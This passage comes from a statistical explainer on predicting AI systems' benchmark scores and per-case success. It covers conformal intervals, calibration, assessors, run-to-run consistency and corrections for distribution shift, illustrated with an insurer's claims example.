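BenchPress also uses the estimated risk to set the width of its conformal intervals, so riskier predictions get wider intervals. It divides the size of each earlier error by the estimated risk of that prediction. For a 90% interval, it takes the 90th percentile of these ratios and multiplies it by the risk of the new prediction.

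The last column shows the margins that would go with a median error of 4.6 points if errors followed a bell curve:

| Coverage | Interval width (points) | Margin on each side (points) | Margin under a bell curve (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.6 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 27.0 | 13.5 | 11.3 |
| 95% | 35.4 | 17.7 | 13.5 |

The 95% margin is almost four times the median error. It is also further above the margin a bell curve would give than the 80% margin is above its own bell-curve equivalent, which suggests that very large errors are more common than a bell curve would imply. A buyer who read "within 4.6 points" as a guarantee would be badly wrong about some models.

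Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked coverage on 23 benchmarks that had scores for at least 30 models. They hid ten of the scores on each benchmark and revealed between 5 and 20 of the others:

| Other models' scores revealed | Coverage of 80% intervals | Median width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.3 |
| 10 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| 15 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 79.8% | 23.0 |

The intervals' coverage was almost exactly right, and they stopped narrowing after about 15 scores. The insurer's regression on twelve systems gives an 80% interval about 34 points wide. If claims were as predictable as a well-covered public benchmark, the insurer could narrow that to about 25 points by using all the public scores instead of one.

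Since predictions get worse when the table lacks recent models, coverage for a new release could be lower than 80%.

### Predicting from a model's size and family

BenchPress needs some of a model's own scores. The statistical model of Cai and colleagues can predict a language model's scores before anyone has run it, if smaller models from the same family already have scores. It gives each language model four abilities: mathematics, instruction following, common-sense reasoning, and logical and linguistic reasoning. Each ability is the sum of a family effect and a part that depends on the model's size and amount of training data. The expected score on a benchmark is

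μ = γ + (1 − γ)/(1 + e^(−η))

where η is a weighted sum of the abilities plus a constant for the benchmark, and γ is the score from pure guessing, such as 25% for questions with four options.

Actual scores vary around μ with a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where φ is larger for more predictable benchmarks. For example, if μ were 70% and φ were 50, the standard deviation would be 6.4 points. A 95% prediction interval would then run from about 57% to 82% even if the analyst knew all the parameters exactly.

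To make an interval, Cai and colleagues draw a plausible set of parameters, a plausible family effect and then a score. They repeat this many times and take the range of the middle 95% of scores. Most intervals for the larger models they withheld were narrow, but the intervals were wide for GPQA and MuSR, where scores do not rise steadily with model size.

Cai and colleagues report that nearly all of the intervals contained the observed score, but they give no percentage. This could mean that the 95% intervals were correct or that they were too wide. The test also could not distinguish 95% coverage from, say, 90%, because it included only about ten models, and a model whose score is poorly predicted on one benchmark is likely to be poorly predicted on others. The four-ability model had an average error of 7.1 points, somewhat more than the 4.8 points of a simpler method with a term for each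 family, but it has the advantage of providing intervals and interpretable abilities.

### Predicting from a description of the task

Sometimes nobody has run any system on the task. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked how well a language model can predict scores from a written description alone. They collected 2,290 published results of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and described each test without giving its name or any results. GPT-5 then predicted each score.

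| Published results | GPT-5's mean error (points) | Mean error if every prediction is the overall average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | 14.7 | 21.4 |
| 2025 | 14.8 | 23.0 |

GPT-5 did equally well on the 2025 results, which appeared after its training data ended, so it probably wasn't relying on memory. Seven doctoral students in the field predicted scores from 20 descriptions each. Their mean error was 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 points from guessing the average on the same sample.

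These are mean errors, which are usually larger than median ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, a mean of 14.8 points corresponds to a median of about 12.5, nearly three times BenchPress's median error. The 95% margin would be about 36 points, so a prediction of 60% for household claims would have a range of 24% to 96%, and the insurer would learn more by testing the system on a dozen claims.

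Park and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of the same dataset would be harder, especially when the scores were far apart. They suggest using such predictions to decide which benchmarks to build or run first. An insurer could use them to choose which kinds of claim to test first.

### Where benchmarks disagree

All these methods depend on benchmarks ranking models somewhat similarly, and benchmarks that test similar abilities often do. *Benchmark^2* (2026) measured this agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Among mathematics benchmarks, τ was 0.88 for MATH-500 and AMC 22-24, and 0.99 for OlympiadBench and OmniMath. These pairs were among those with the strongest agreement, so τ for two mathematics benchmarks will often be lower.

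Agreement is much less consistent for agents, where Bandel and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85. If scores were related about as strongly as ranks, knowing an agent's score on one benchmark would reduce the spread of predictions for another by 47% at a correlation of 0.85, but by only 5% at 0.32. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* quotes Bandel and colleagues as concluding that current agents are optimised for particular kinds of task and do not generalise robustly. Differences in the tools and instructions around the model may also contribute, since they can make an agent well suited to one benchmark and badly suited to another.

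Agreement was lowest among safety tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how 12 models ranked on four benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, such as carrying out harmful requests or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings, was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance. Twelve models are too few to rule out a modest relation, but the results don't justify a buyer using one of these scores to predict another. The benchmark in BenchPress's table with the weakest correlation to any other was also a collection of safety tests.

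### A forecast of time horizons

The statistical consultant fitted a line to about eight models and predicted that Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have an 80% time horizon of 5.5 hours, but gave no uncertainty interval. METR later measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version, so the prediction was about 1.8 times the measured value.

The regression formula for predicting one new system's result shows how surprising this should have been. Suppose the eight models were evenly spaced on the index and Mythos Preview was one step beyond the last. With so few models, *t* is 2.45, and Mythos Preview's distance from the average index score widens the interval further. If time horizons typically differed from the line by only 20%, the 95% prediction interval would run from about 3.1 to 9.8 hours, with METR's result at its lower edge.

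The true spread around the line could be larger than 20%, since METR's estimates are very uncertain. The miss is therefore weak evidence that the relationship had stopped holding, especially because METR had not tested the launched version. It is stronger evidence that a forecaster with eight data points should publish a range.

### Benchmarks predicted from benchmarks

The hidden scores in these studies were test results, so a prediction can be accurate even when the tests are poor guides to real work. If a developer trains a model on questions like those in many public benchmarks, its known and hidden scores will be too high, and BenchPress will correctly predict the inflated scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cites a review that found serious flaws in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks, such as giving credit for wrong results or letting a trivial agent pass. Accurate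 predictions of scores on these benchmarks will include the effects of those flaws.

The error of 4.6 points therefore does not apply to household claims. The insurer could measure the error for claims by adding its twelve claims scores to the public table as a new column. It would hide each score in turn, predict it from the rest of the table, and compare the prediction with the actual score. Twelve comparisons would give only a rough estimate of the error, but the estimate would be based on the insurer's own work.

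## The chance of success on a single new case

The regression predicted that System A would get 64% of claims right, with a 95% interval from 36% to 92%. This is a forecast of System A's average accuracy, but a claims handler wants to know whether its recommendation on the next claim is right.

### Why one claim has no useful interval

A single claim is either right or wrong, so an interval for it can only be a list of possible outcomes. Statisticians call such a list a prediction set and calculate it to contain the actual outcome at a stated rate. For 95% coverage, it depends on the chance of success like this:

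| Chance of success | 95% prediction set |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | Right |
| Between 5% and 95% | Right or wrong |
| 5% or less | Wrong |

The set contains both outcomes when the chance of success is 64%, and it would also contain both at 51% or 94%. A system with a 94% chance of success fails about an eighth as often as one with a 51% chance, so the insurer should report the probability itself.

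The insurer can state this probability as a single number even though the interval for average accuracy is wide. If System A's accuracy were equally likely to be 44% or 84%, the chance that its next recommendation is right would be the average of the two, 64%, the same as if the insurer knew the accuracy to be exactly 64%. But after ten right recommendations in a row, an insurer who started with the two possibilities could be almost sure that the accuracy is 84%, while one who knew it to be 64% would still expect 64%.

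### The next 50 claims

Uncertainty about accuracy does matter for a batch, because the same unknown accuracy affects every claim in it. If *p* is the forecast accuracy and *m* the number of claims, the variance of the share that System A gets right is roughly

variance of the accuracy forecast + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*

The second term is the binomial variance, which comes from which claims happen to arrive and from chance in the answers. For System A, the accuracy forecast has a standard error of 12.4 points, or a variance of 153 squared points. With 50 claims, the binomial variance is 0.64 × 0.36/50 = 0.0046, or 46 squared points. The square root of the two variances' sum is 14.1 points. Multiplying by the regression's *t* of 2.23 gives a margin of 31 points, so the insurer should expect between 33% and 95% of the next 50 recommendations to be right.

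| Claims in the batch | 95% margin if accuracy is known to be 64% (points) | 95% margin with the regression forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.3 | 31.4 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 28.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 27.8 |
| Very many | close to 0 | 27.6 |

Waiting for a larger batch hardly helps while the insurer relies on the regression. Testing System A on claims helps much more. If it got 64% of *n* old claims right, the 95% margin for the next *m* would be

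1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*))

For 200 old claims and 50 new ones, the margin is 15 points, half the margin from the regression. Even an unlimited number of old claims would reduce the 15 points only to 13.3, because the outcomes of the 50 new claims would still vary.

Both formulas treat the claims as independent. If all 50 claims came from one storm and had an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the margin calculated for a known accuracy would rise from 13 points to about 25.

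### Failures that have not happened yet

Some failures are rare but serious, such as paying out on a cancelled policy. Suppose System A never did this in 300 test claims. If its true failure rate is *q*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%. Since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 4.9%, the bound after 300 cases without a failure is about 1%. When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

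| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

An insurer with 100,000 claims a year could therefore see no failures in the 300 test claims and still make about 1,000 such payments a year. One failure in the test would raise the bound to 1.6%.

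If the insurer wants a best guess rather than a bound, it can start by treating every failure rate as equally likely. The chance of a failure on the next claim is then 1/302, or about 0.3%. This figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, because the test contains no failures from which to estimate the rate.

Ordinary testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing alone, an aircraft maker would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. The insurer could instead use an ordinary software check to block payments on cancelled policies, which would not depend on System A's failure rate.

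### Probabilities that differ from case to case

An average accuracy of 64% can cover claims with very different chances of success. For example, out of 100 claims, System A might get 54 of 60 routine ones right (90%) but only 10 of 40 difficult ones (25%), which averages to 64%. If handlers checked the 40 difficult claims, they would find 30 of the 36 errors. If they knew only the average, they would have to pick 40 claims at random and would find about 14.

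AUROC, the measure used in the sepsis studies, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The 64 successes and 36 failures form 2,304 pairs. In 1,620 of them, the success is a routine claim and the failure a difficult one, so the success has the higher forecast. In another 624, both claims are of the same kind, so their forecasts tie. The AUROC of these forecasts is therefore (1,620 + 312)/2,304 = 0.84. If every claim had the same forecast, all the pairs would tie and the AUROC would be 0.5.

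The next table adds another way of dividing the same claims, with an AUROC of 0.75. To calculate the costs, we assume a check costs $20 and finds any error, an undetected error costs $100, and handlers check whichever claims are worth checking.

| Forecasts for 100 claims | AUROC | Errors found by checking 40 claims | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% for all | 0.50 | 14 of 36 | $2,000 |
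| 83% for 60 claims, 35% for 40 | 0.75 | 26 of 36 | $1,800 |
| 90% for 60 claims, 25% for 40 | 0.84 | 30 of 36 | $1,400 |

A check is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 20%. If every claim has the same forecast, handlers have to check all 100, but with either of the other two sets of forecasts they can skip checking the 60 routine claims.

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving every forecast would leave it unchanged, but the handlers would then check far too many claims. A common separate measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the cases into groups by forecast, often ten groups from 0–10% to 90–100%, and finds the absolute difference between the average forecast and the share of successes in each group. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each group. If System A got 51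 of the 60 routine claims right (85%) after a forecast of 90%, and the forecast for the difficult claims matched the share it got right, the ECE would be 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

An insurer that forecasts 64% for every claim has an ECE of zero if the overall success rate is 64%, even though its forecasts don't distinguish one claim from another. In a small test, ECE can also be high by chance. With 200 claims spread evenly over ten groups, perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an ECE of about 0.07.

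### Predicting success from what a question demands

Researchers train a second model, called an assessor, to predict whether a system will succeed on a given case. One such method is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), published in *Nature* in April 2026 by Zhou and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-R1's AIME score to show how little an average reveals about single problems.

ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for areas of knowledge, and the other two are for how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A puzzle about somebody's false belief might get a 4 for social understanding and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

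GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written descriptions of each level. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 examples and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good.

A model's results on the rated questions give its ability profile. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding many more level-5 questions would pull that average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

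Profiles can explain why scores on similar benchmarks differ. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where the typical question demands level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, but only 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where some demands reach level 4 or 5.

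For numerical forecasts, Zhou and colleagues gave the 19 ratings to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort questions into groups by their ratings and estimate the success rate in each group. The forecast is the average of the trees' estimates. They trained a separate forest for each of 15 language models, using only that model's results, and tested it on questions left out of training. In the easiest test, the training data included other questions from the same tasks. In the harder tests, they left out whole tasks or whole benchmarks.

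| Questions to predict | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These figures are averages weighted toward the more accurate models, and the preprint by Zhou and colleagues reports the same ones. Using a model's average score as the prediction for every case would give an AUROC of 0.5 in all three tests.

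The researchers also trained a language model to predict success from the text of each question. On familiar tasks, its AUROC matched the random forest's, but its ECE was about 0.04 instead of 0.01. On new tasks, its AUROC fell to 0.79 and its ECE rose to 0.075. It needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model it assessed, while the random forest needed four seconds on a laptop once GPT-4o had rated the questions.

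Household claims would be like a new benchmark, so the insurer should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75 than to 0.84. It might be even lower for a reasoning model, because on new benchmarks AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the 63 tasks in their collection leave many combinations of demands uncovered, and because few of the questions are hard enough to make strong models fail.

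The second cause probably matters more now. The newest of the 15 models date from December 2024 and January 2025, and one of them, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. An assessor for a current system would have fewer failures to learn from unless someone added harder questions.

The selection of questions also makes prediction easier. The researchers removed about 12% of the questions at the last stage because two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. An insurer cannot leave out claims on which its experts disagree. The scales cover only text, while claim files also contain photographs.

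Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the success of models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The AUROCs for these two models on familiar tasks are 0.88 and 0.87, so the 88% may be an AUROC, which is not the percentage of forecasts that are right. If the figure is accuracy, the right comparison is with always predicting success, which would be correct for GPT-4o 71% of the time.

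The insurer could train a simpler assessor on its own marked claims. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their ratings predicted success almost as well as all 19, so a few features might be enough, such as the number of documents and whether any are scans. With 200 claims and about 72 errors, the forecasts would be rough, but they would be based on the kind of claim the insurer handles.

### Asking the system how confident it is

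Probabilities can also come from the system itself. Rabanser and colleagues asked AI agents to rate their confidence after each attempt at a case. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its cases about airline bookings.

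Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. The models' ability to tell their successes from their failures had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. An agent's stated confidence can therefore match how often it succeeds but give little indication of which answers are wrong, so it would help the insurer estimate the number of errors in a batch but not find them.

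Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same researchers, drew a harsher conclusion from an earlier set of 14 models, that most agents cannot distinguish the tasks they will complete correctly from those they will fail. The later τ-bench results suggest that this is too broad for current models doing customer service. But 26 cases is a small sample, and if an agent fails five of them, its AUROC depends on how confident it was in those five.

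Wrong answer keys can make a well-calibrated system look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the original 50 airline cases because an earlier study had found errors in them. When the agents were scored on the 26 verified cases instead of the full set, their measured calibration improved more than any other aspect of reliability. Marking errors could also affect the insurer's test. If System A were right on 90% of routine claims and handlers mismarked one claim in ten at random, the system would appear to be right on only 82%. A second handler should therefore mark at least some of the test claims independently.

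Confidence ratings are also available later than an assessor's forecast, because the system has to attempt the case first. The delay matters little if a handler reads the system's recommendation before anyone acts on it, but an agent that issues refunds by itself may already have issued one by the time its confidence rating is available.

### Results that change from run to run

A 64% chance of success on a claim can come from differences between claims, from random variation in System A's answers, or from both. Running System A repeatedly on the same claims shows which of these applies, as with the two benchmarks on which a system scored 75%.

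Rabanser and colleagues ran each case five times and calculated what they call outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of its attempts at a case, its consistency on that case is (2*p̂* − 1)². Overall consistency is the average over all cases.

| Successes in five runs | Consistency on that case |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Consider two systems that both average 80%. One always succeeds on the same four fifths of cases and has a consistency of 1. The other has an 80% chance on every case, and its consistency over five runs would average about 0.49. (With only five runs, even a system with a 50% chance on every case would average 0.2, so low values need careful reading.)

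The two systems need different remedies. According to the comment from Princeton University, failures on a fixed, identifiable set of cases allow targeted fixes. The insurer could send those claims to a person. Random failures don't allow targeted fixes, but repetition can reduce them. If the less consistent system answered each yes-or-no question five times and the insurer took the majority answer, accuracy would rise from 80% to about 94%. Repetition wouldn't change the consistent system's accuracy.

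Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so most of the variation for those models came from other sources, such as small numerical differences that vary with server load. In the LeetCode experiment, however, models usually passed or failed a problem every time. An agent's work has many more steps than a short program, so an early difference has more chances to affect the outcome.

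Consistency figures also weight all failures equally. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured the size of one system's errors across 20 attempts at the same case. They gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, then OpenAI's most advanced model for programming, the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition. Without seeing the data, each entrant had to write a program that estimates the effect of a treatment in 7,700 data sets.

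Three of the 20 programs did not run. Eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranking human experts in the original competition, and none matched the best. Five of the programs that ran made extreme errors. Their typical errors ranged from 3 to more than 200 billion standard deviations of the outcome, on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect. The average error across the 17 working programs would be about 19 billion standard deviations, which is not typical of any of them.

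A user who ran the case once could have received a respectable analysis or a useless one. Counting the eight comparable programs as successes gives a success rate of 40%, with a Wilson interval from 22% to 61%. The rate comes from one case and one model, so it will not apply to other work. But the spread of results is a good reason to report how often a system makes very large errors alongside its chance of success.

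### Intervals for graded quality

Some work can be graded by degree. If System A also wrote letters to claimants, the insurer might grade each letter for clarity or completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction interval for a single letter's grade can then be useful, because the grade can take many values.

Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, tested three ways to calculate such intervals for 11 sets of summaries, translations, programs and other long answers. They had Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, write three answers to each question. In the first method, they measured how closely the three answers agreed. In the second, they asked the model how confident it was. For both, they trained a random forest on graded examples to relate the agreement or confidence to quality. In the third, they showed the model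 up to 16 graded examples and asked it to predict the grade and a 95% interval directly.

| Basis of the prediction | Typical error (on a scale from 0 to 1) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among three answers | 0.14 | 79% |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.15 | 6% to 16% |
| The model as judge | 0.22 to 0.23 | 43% to 44% |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and the first row is for the best of five measures of agreement. Even that method's intervals missed about one grade in five, when they should have missed one in twenty. The intervals based on stated confidence were almost useless, although the predictions at their centres were nearly as accurate as the first method's. Hsu and colleagues attribute much of the overconfidence to the random forest. Another regression method, XGBoost, had much better coverage but did worse on other measures. Hsu and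 colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 under the title *PIE*, and now report that regression gives well-calibrated intervals.

Correct intervals would often be wide. If errors follow a bell curve, a typical error of 0.14 requires a 95% interval that extends about 0.27 on either side of the prediction, so it spans more than half of the scale. For the correctness of function calls (instructions that a model sends to other software), the typical error was at least 0.36, so the interval would cover most or all of the scale. For the fluency of summaries, the typical error was only 0.02, but the grades were easy to predict because nearly all of them were similar.

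Human ratings were also hard to predict. On a set of answers from GPT-4, the method based on stated confidence had a typical error of 0.26, so an interval around each prediction would have to extend about half the scale in either direction. The method based on agreement could not be used there because the data had only one answer per rating.

Fitting the prediction rule takes few examples. With 16 graded answers, the method based on agreement had a typical error of 0.17, not much worse than with the full training data. Checking the intervals takes more examples. The insurer could do this with split conformal prediction, by grading another 100 letters, comparing each grade with its prediction, and taking the 96th smallest error as the 95% margin. If that margin were 0.3, a letter with a predicted grade of 0.9 would have an interval from 0.6 to 1. A handler could then read every letter whose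 interval extends below the lowest acceptable grade.

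## Intervals and calibration when cases in use differ from cases tested

The insurer graded 100 letters and used the prediction errors to set its margin for a new letter's grade. That margin has the right coverage only while new letters come from the same kinds of claims as the graded ones. A storm or a new type of policy could change the claims within weeks. Researchers call a difference between tested cases and cases in use a distribution shift. Such shifts are common. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that people's prompts to language models change significantly over time and differ between user groups and regions.

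### A changed mix and a changed chance of success

In a new version of the example, the insurer tests System A on 500 old claims. System A gets 95% of the 400 simple claims right and 60% of the 100 complex ones. Its overall accuracy is 88% (440 of 500), with a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 91%. The insurer then uses System A in a department where 60% of claims are complex. If its accuracy on each kind of claim stays the same, its expected accuracy there is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%, far below the interval.

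Here only the mix of cases has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. System A's accuracy on a given kind of claim could also change. For example, new policy wording might reduce its accuracy on complex claims from 60% to 45%. The table shows each change separately and both together, with the expected calibration error (ECE) of two sets of forecasts. One set puts the chance of success at 88% for every claim, and the other puts it at 95% for simple claims and 60% for complex claims.

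| Situation | Complex claims | Accuracy on complex claims | Overall accuracy | ECE, 88% for all | ECE, forecasts by kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 20% | 60% | 88% | 0 | 0 |
| Changed mix | 60% | 60% | 74% | 0.14 | 0 |
| Changed chance of success | 20% | 45% | 85% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Both | 60% | 45% | 65% | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The flat forecast, which gives every case the average chance of success, was perfectly calibrated on the test but is 14 points too high after the mix of cases changes. Separate forecasts for each kind of case stay calibrated after a change of mix, which is another reason to prefer them to an average. Neither type of forecast stays calibrated when the chance of success within a kind changes.

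Whether the mix of cases or the chance of success has changed can depend on what the insurer records. Suppose half of the 100 complex claims contained scanned letters, and System A got 40% of those right and 80% of the others. If seven eighths of the complex claims in use contain scans, its accuracy on complex claims falls to 45%. An insurer that records only whether a claim is simple or complex would see a changed chance of success, while one that also records scans would see a changed mix, which it can correct for. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines this problem for variables that a language model cannot capture from the text, and argues that they can distort evaluations even after the usual corrections.

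Small changes in a question can also lower accuracy substantially. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that accuracy on one simple language task fell from 98% to 71% when the researchers rephrased the sentences, and to 83% when they changed the language. On a task about prices, typing errors reduced accuracy from 96% to 80%.

### Reweighting the old results

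To correct for a changed mix, the insurer can give each old claim an importance weight, the share of such claims in use divided by their share in the test. Simple claims get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and complex claims get 0.6/0.2 = 3. The reweighted accuracy is the total weight of the claims System A got right, divided by the total weight of all the claims:

(380 × 0.5 + 60 × 3)/(400 × 0.5 + 100 × 3) = 370/500 = 74%

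The standard error combines the uncertainty for the two kinds of claim:

√(0.4² × 0.95 × 0.05/400 + 0.6² × 0.60 × 0.40/100) = 3.0 points

The 95% interval is therefore roughly 68% to 80%, twice as wide as the original one. It is wider because most of the weight now rests on only 100 claims. Statisticians describe this loss with the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the insurer, this is 500²/(400 × 0.5² + 100 × 3²) = 250, so the 500 old claims are worth about as much as 250 claims drawn from the new mix. (The formula is approximate. It implies a margin of 5.4 points instead of 5.8, because the claims with the largest weights also have the most variable results.)

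To reduce the margin, the insurer should therefore mark complex claims next. Another 200 complex claims would reduce it from 5.8 points to 3.4, while another 200 simple ones would leave it at 5.8.

The weights may also be uncertain. If the insurer estimated the 60% share from only 100 recent claims, the margin would rise to 6.7 points. If the insurer also recorded scans and corrected for them, the estimate would be 65%, with an effective sample size of 166 and a margin of 7.2 points.

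Reweighting requires every kind of case in use to appear in the test as well, a condition called overlap. If a tenth of the claims in use were floods and the test contained none, reweighting could not correct for their absence. System A might get all the floods right or all of them wrong, so with 74% accuracy on the other claims, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 67% to 77%, before allowing for sampling error.

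### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied importance weights to conformal intervals. The ordinary method takes the margin from the sorted sizes of earlier errors and counts each error equally. For a 95% interval around the grade of a new letter, the weighted version works like this:

1. Record the size of the prediction error for each letter in the calibration group, as in the ordinary method.
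2. Give each of those letters its importance weight.
3. Work out the weight of the new letter in the same way, and attach it to an imaginary error of infinite size, since the real error is unknown.
4. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Go through the errors from smallest to largest, adding up their weights until the sum reaches 0.95. The error at that point is the margin.

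Suppose 80 of the insurer's 100 graded letters concerned simple claims and had errors below 0.15. The other 20 concerned complex claims and had errors of 0.15, 0.16 and so on up to 0.34. The ordinary method takes the 96th smallest error, which is 0.30. If 60% of letters in use concern complex claims, coverage falls from 95% to about 86%.

With weights of 0.5 and 3, the 100 letters have a total weight of 100, and a new letter about a complex claim raises it to 103. The 99 smallest errors have a combined weight of 97, which is only 94% of the total, so the margin has to be the largest error, 0.34. For a new letter about a simple claim, the margin is 0.33. A 99% interval for the letter about a complex claim would be infinite, because that letter has 3% of the total weight.

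Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise. They chose test cases whose mix differed from the calibration data in a known way, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with 90% intervals.

| Method | Cases to predict | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Same mix | 90.2% |
| Ordinary | Changed mix | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true weights | Changed mix | 90.8% |
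| Weighted, estimated weights | Changed mix | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between repetitions with weights than without a shift because the effective sample size was smaller. An insurer with one calibration group could therefore have noticeably lower coverage than the average. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that aiming for somewhat higher coverage can protect against this with high probability.

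The guarantee requires that the chance of each outcome for a given case stay the same, that calibration cases and cases in use overlap, and that the weights be correct relative to one another. To estimate the weights, Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish calibration cases from cases in use. If the classifier gives a case a probability *c* of coming from use, its weight is *c*/(1 − *c*). This requires a good number of cases from use, but not their outcomes.

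Estimating weights is much harder for text than for five measurements of a wing. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) convert each question into a list of 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers, then train the classifier on these lists. They also replace the new case's weight with the largest weight in the calibration group, which makes infinite intervals less likely.

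The study tested 16 open language models on multiple-choice questions, using one of 17 subjects for calibration and another for testing, which gives 272 pairs of subjects. The conformal method gives a set of possible answers for each question. Ordinary 90% sets are meant to include the correct answer 90% of the time, but their coverage fell well below that on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several. Reweighting raised the median coverage of all 16 models and made the sets somewhat larger. Coverage improved most where it had been lowest with the ordinary sets.

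Sometimes the insurer can't describe the new mix in advance. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which subpopulation a new case belongs to. In a test of detecting language models' false statements, the ordinary and adaptive methods both came close to the target on average, but the ordinary method's results varied more across mixes.

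### A bound on lost coverage

Weighted conformal prediction corrects a shift that the analyst can describe. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, instead calculate how much coverage an interval can lose through any shift. The analyst fixes a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for example by giving older cases smaller weights. Then

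lost coverage ≤ Σ*wᵢdᵢ*/(1 + Σ*wᵢ*)

where *dᵢ* measures how much the distribution of the errors changes if the *i*-th case and the new one swap places. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent cases, *dᵢ* is at most 2δ − δ², where δ is the distance between the distributions of the two cases' own errors.

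If the cases are exchangeable, every *dᵢ* is zero and no coverage is lost, whatever fixed weights the analyst chose. But the guarantee for the importance weights of Tibshirani and colleagues no longer holds if the analyst applies them when there was no shift.

The bound is most useful for gradual change. Suppose the insurer has graded ten letters a month for 50 months, and the distance between an old letter's error and a new one's grows by 0.01 a month. If all 500 letters have equal weight, the coverage of a 95% interval could fall by up to 42 percentage points. Using only the last five months of letters would limit the loss to 6 points, but the margin would then depend on only 50 errors.

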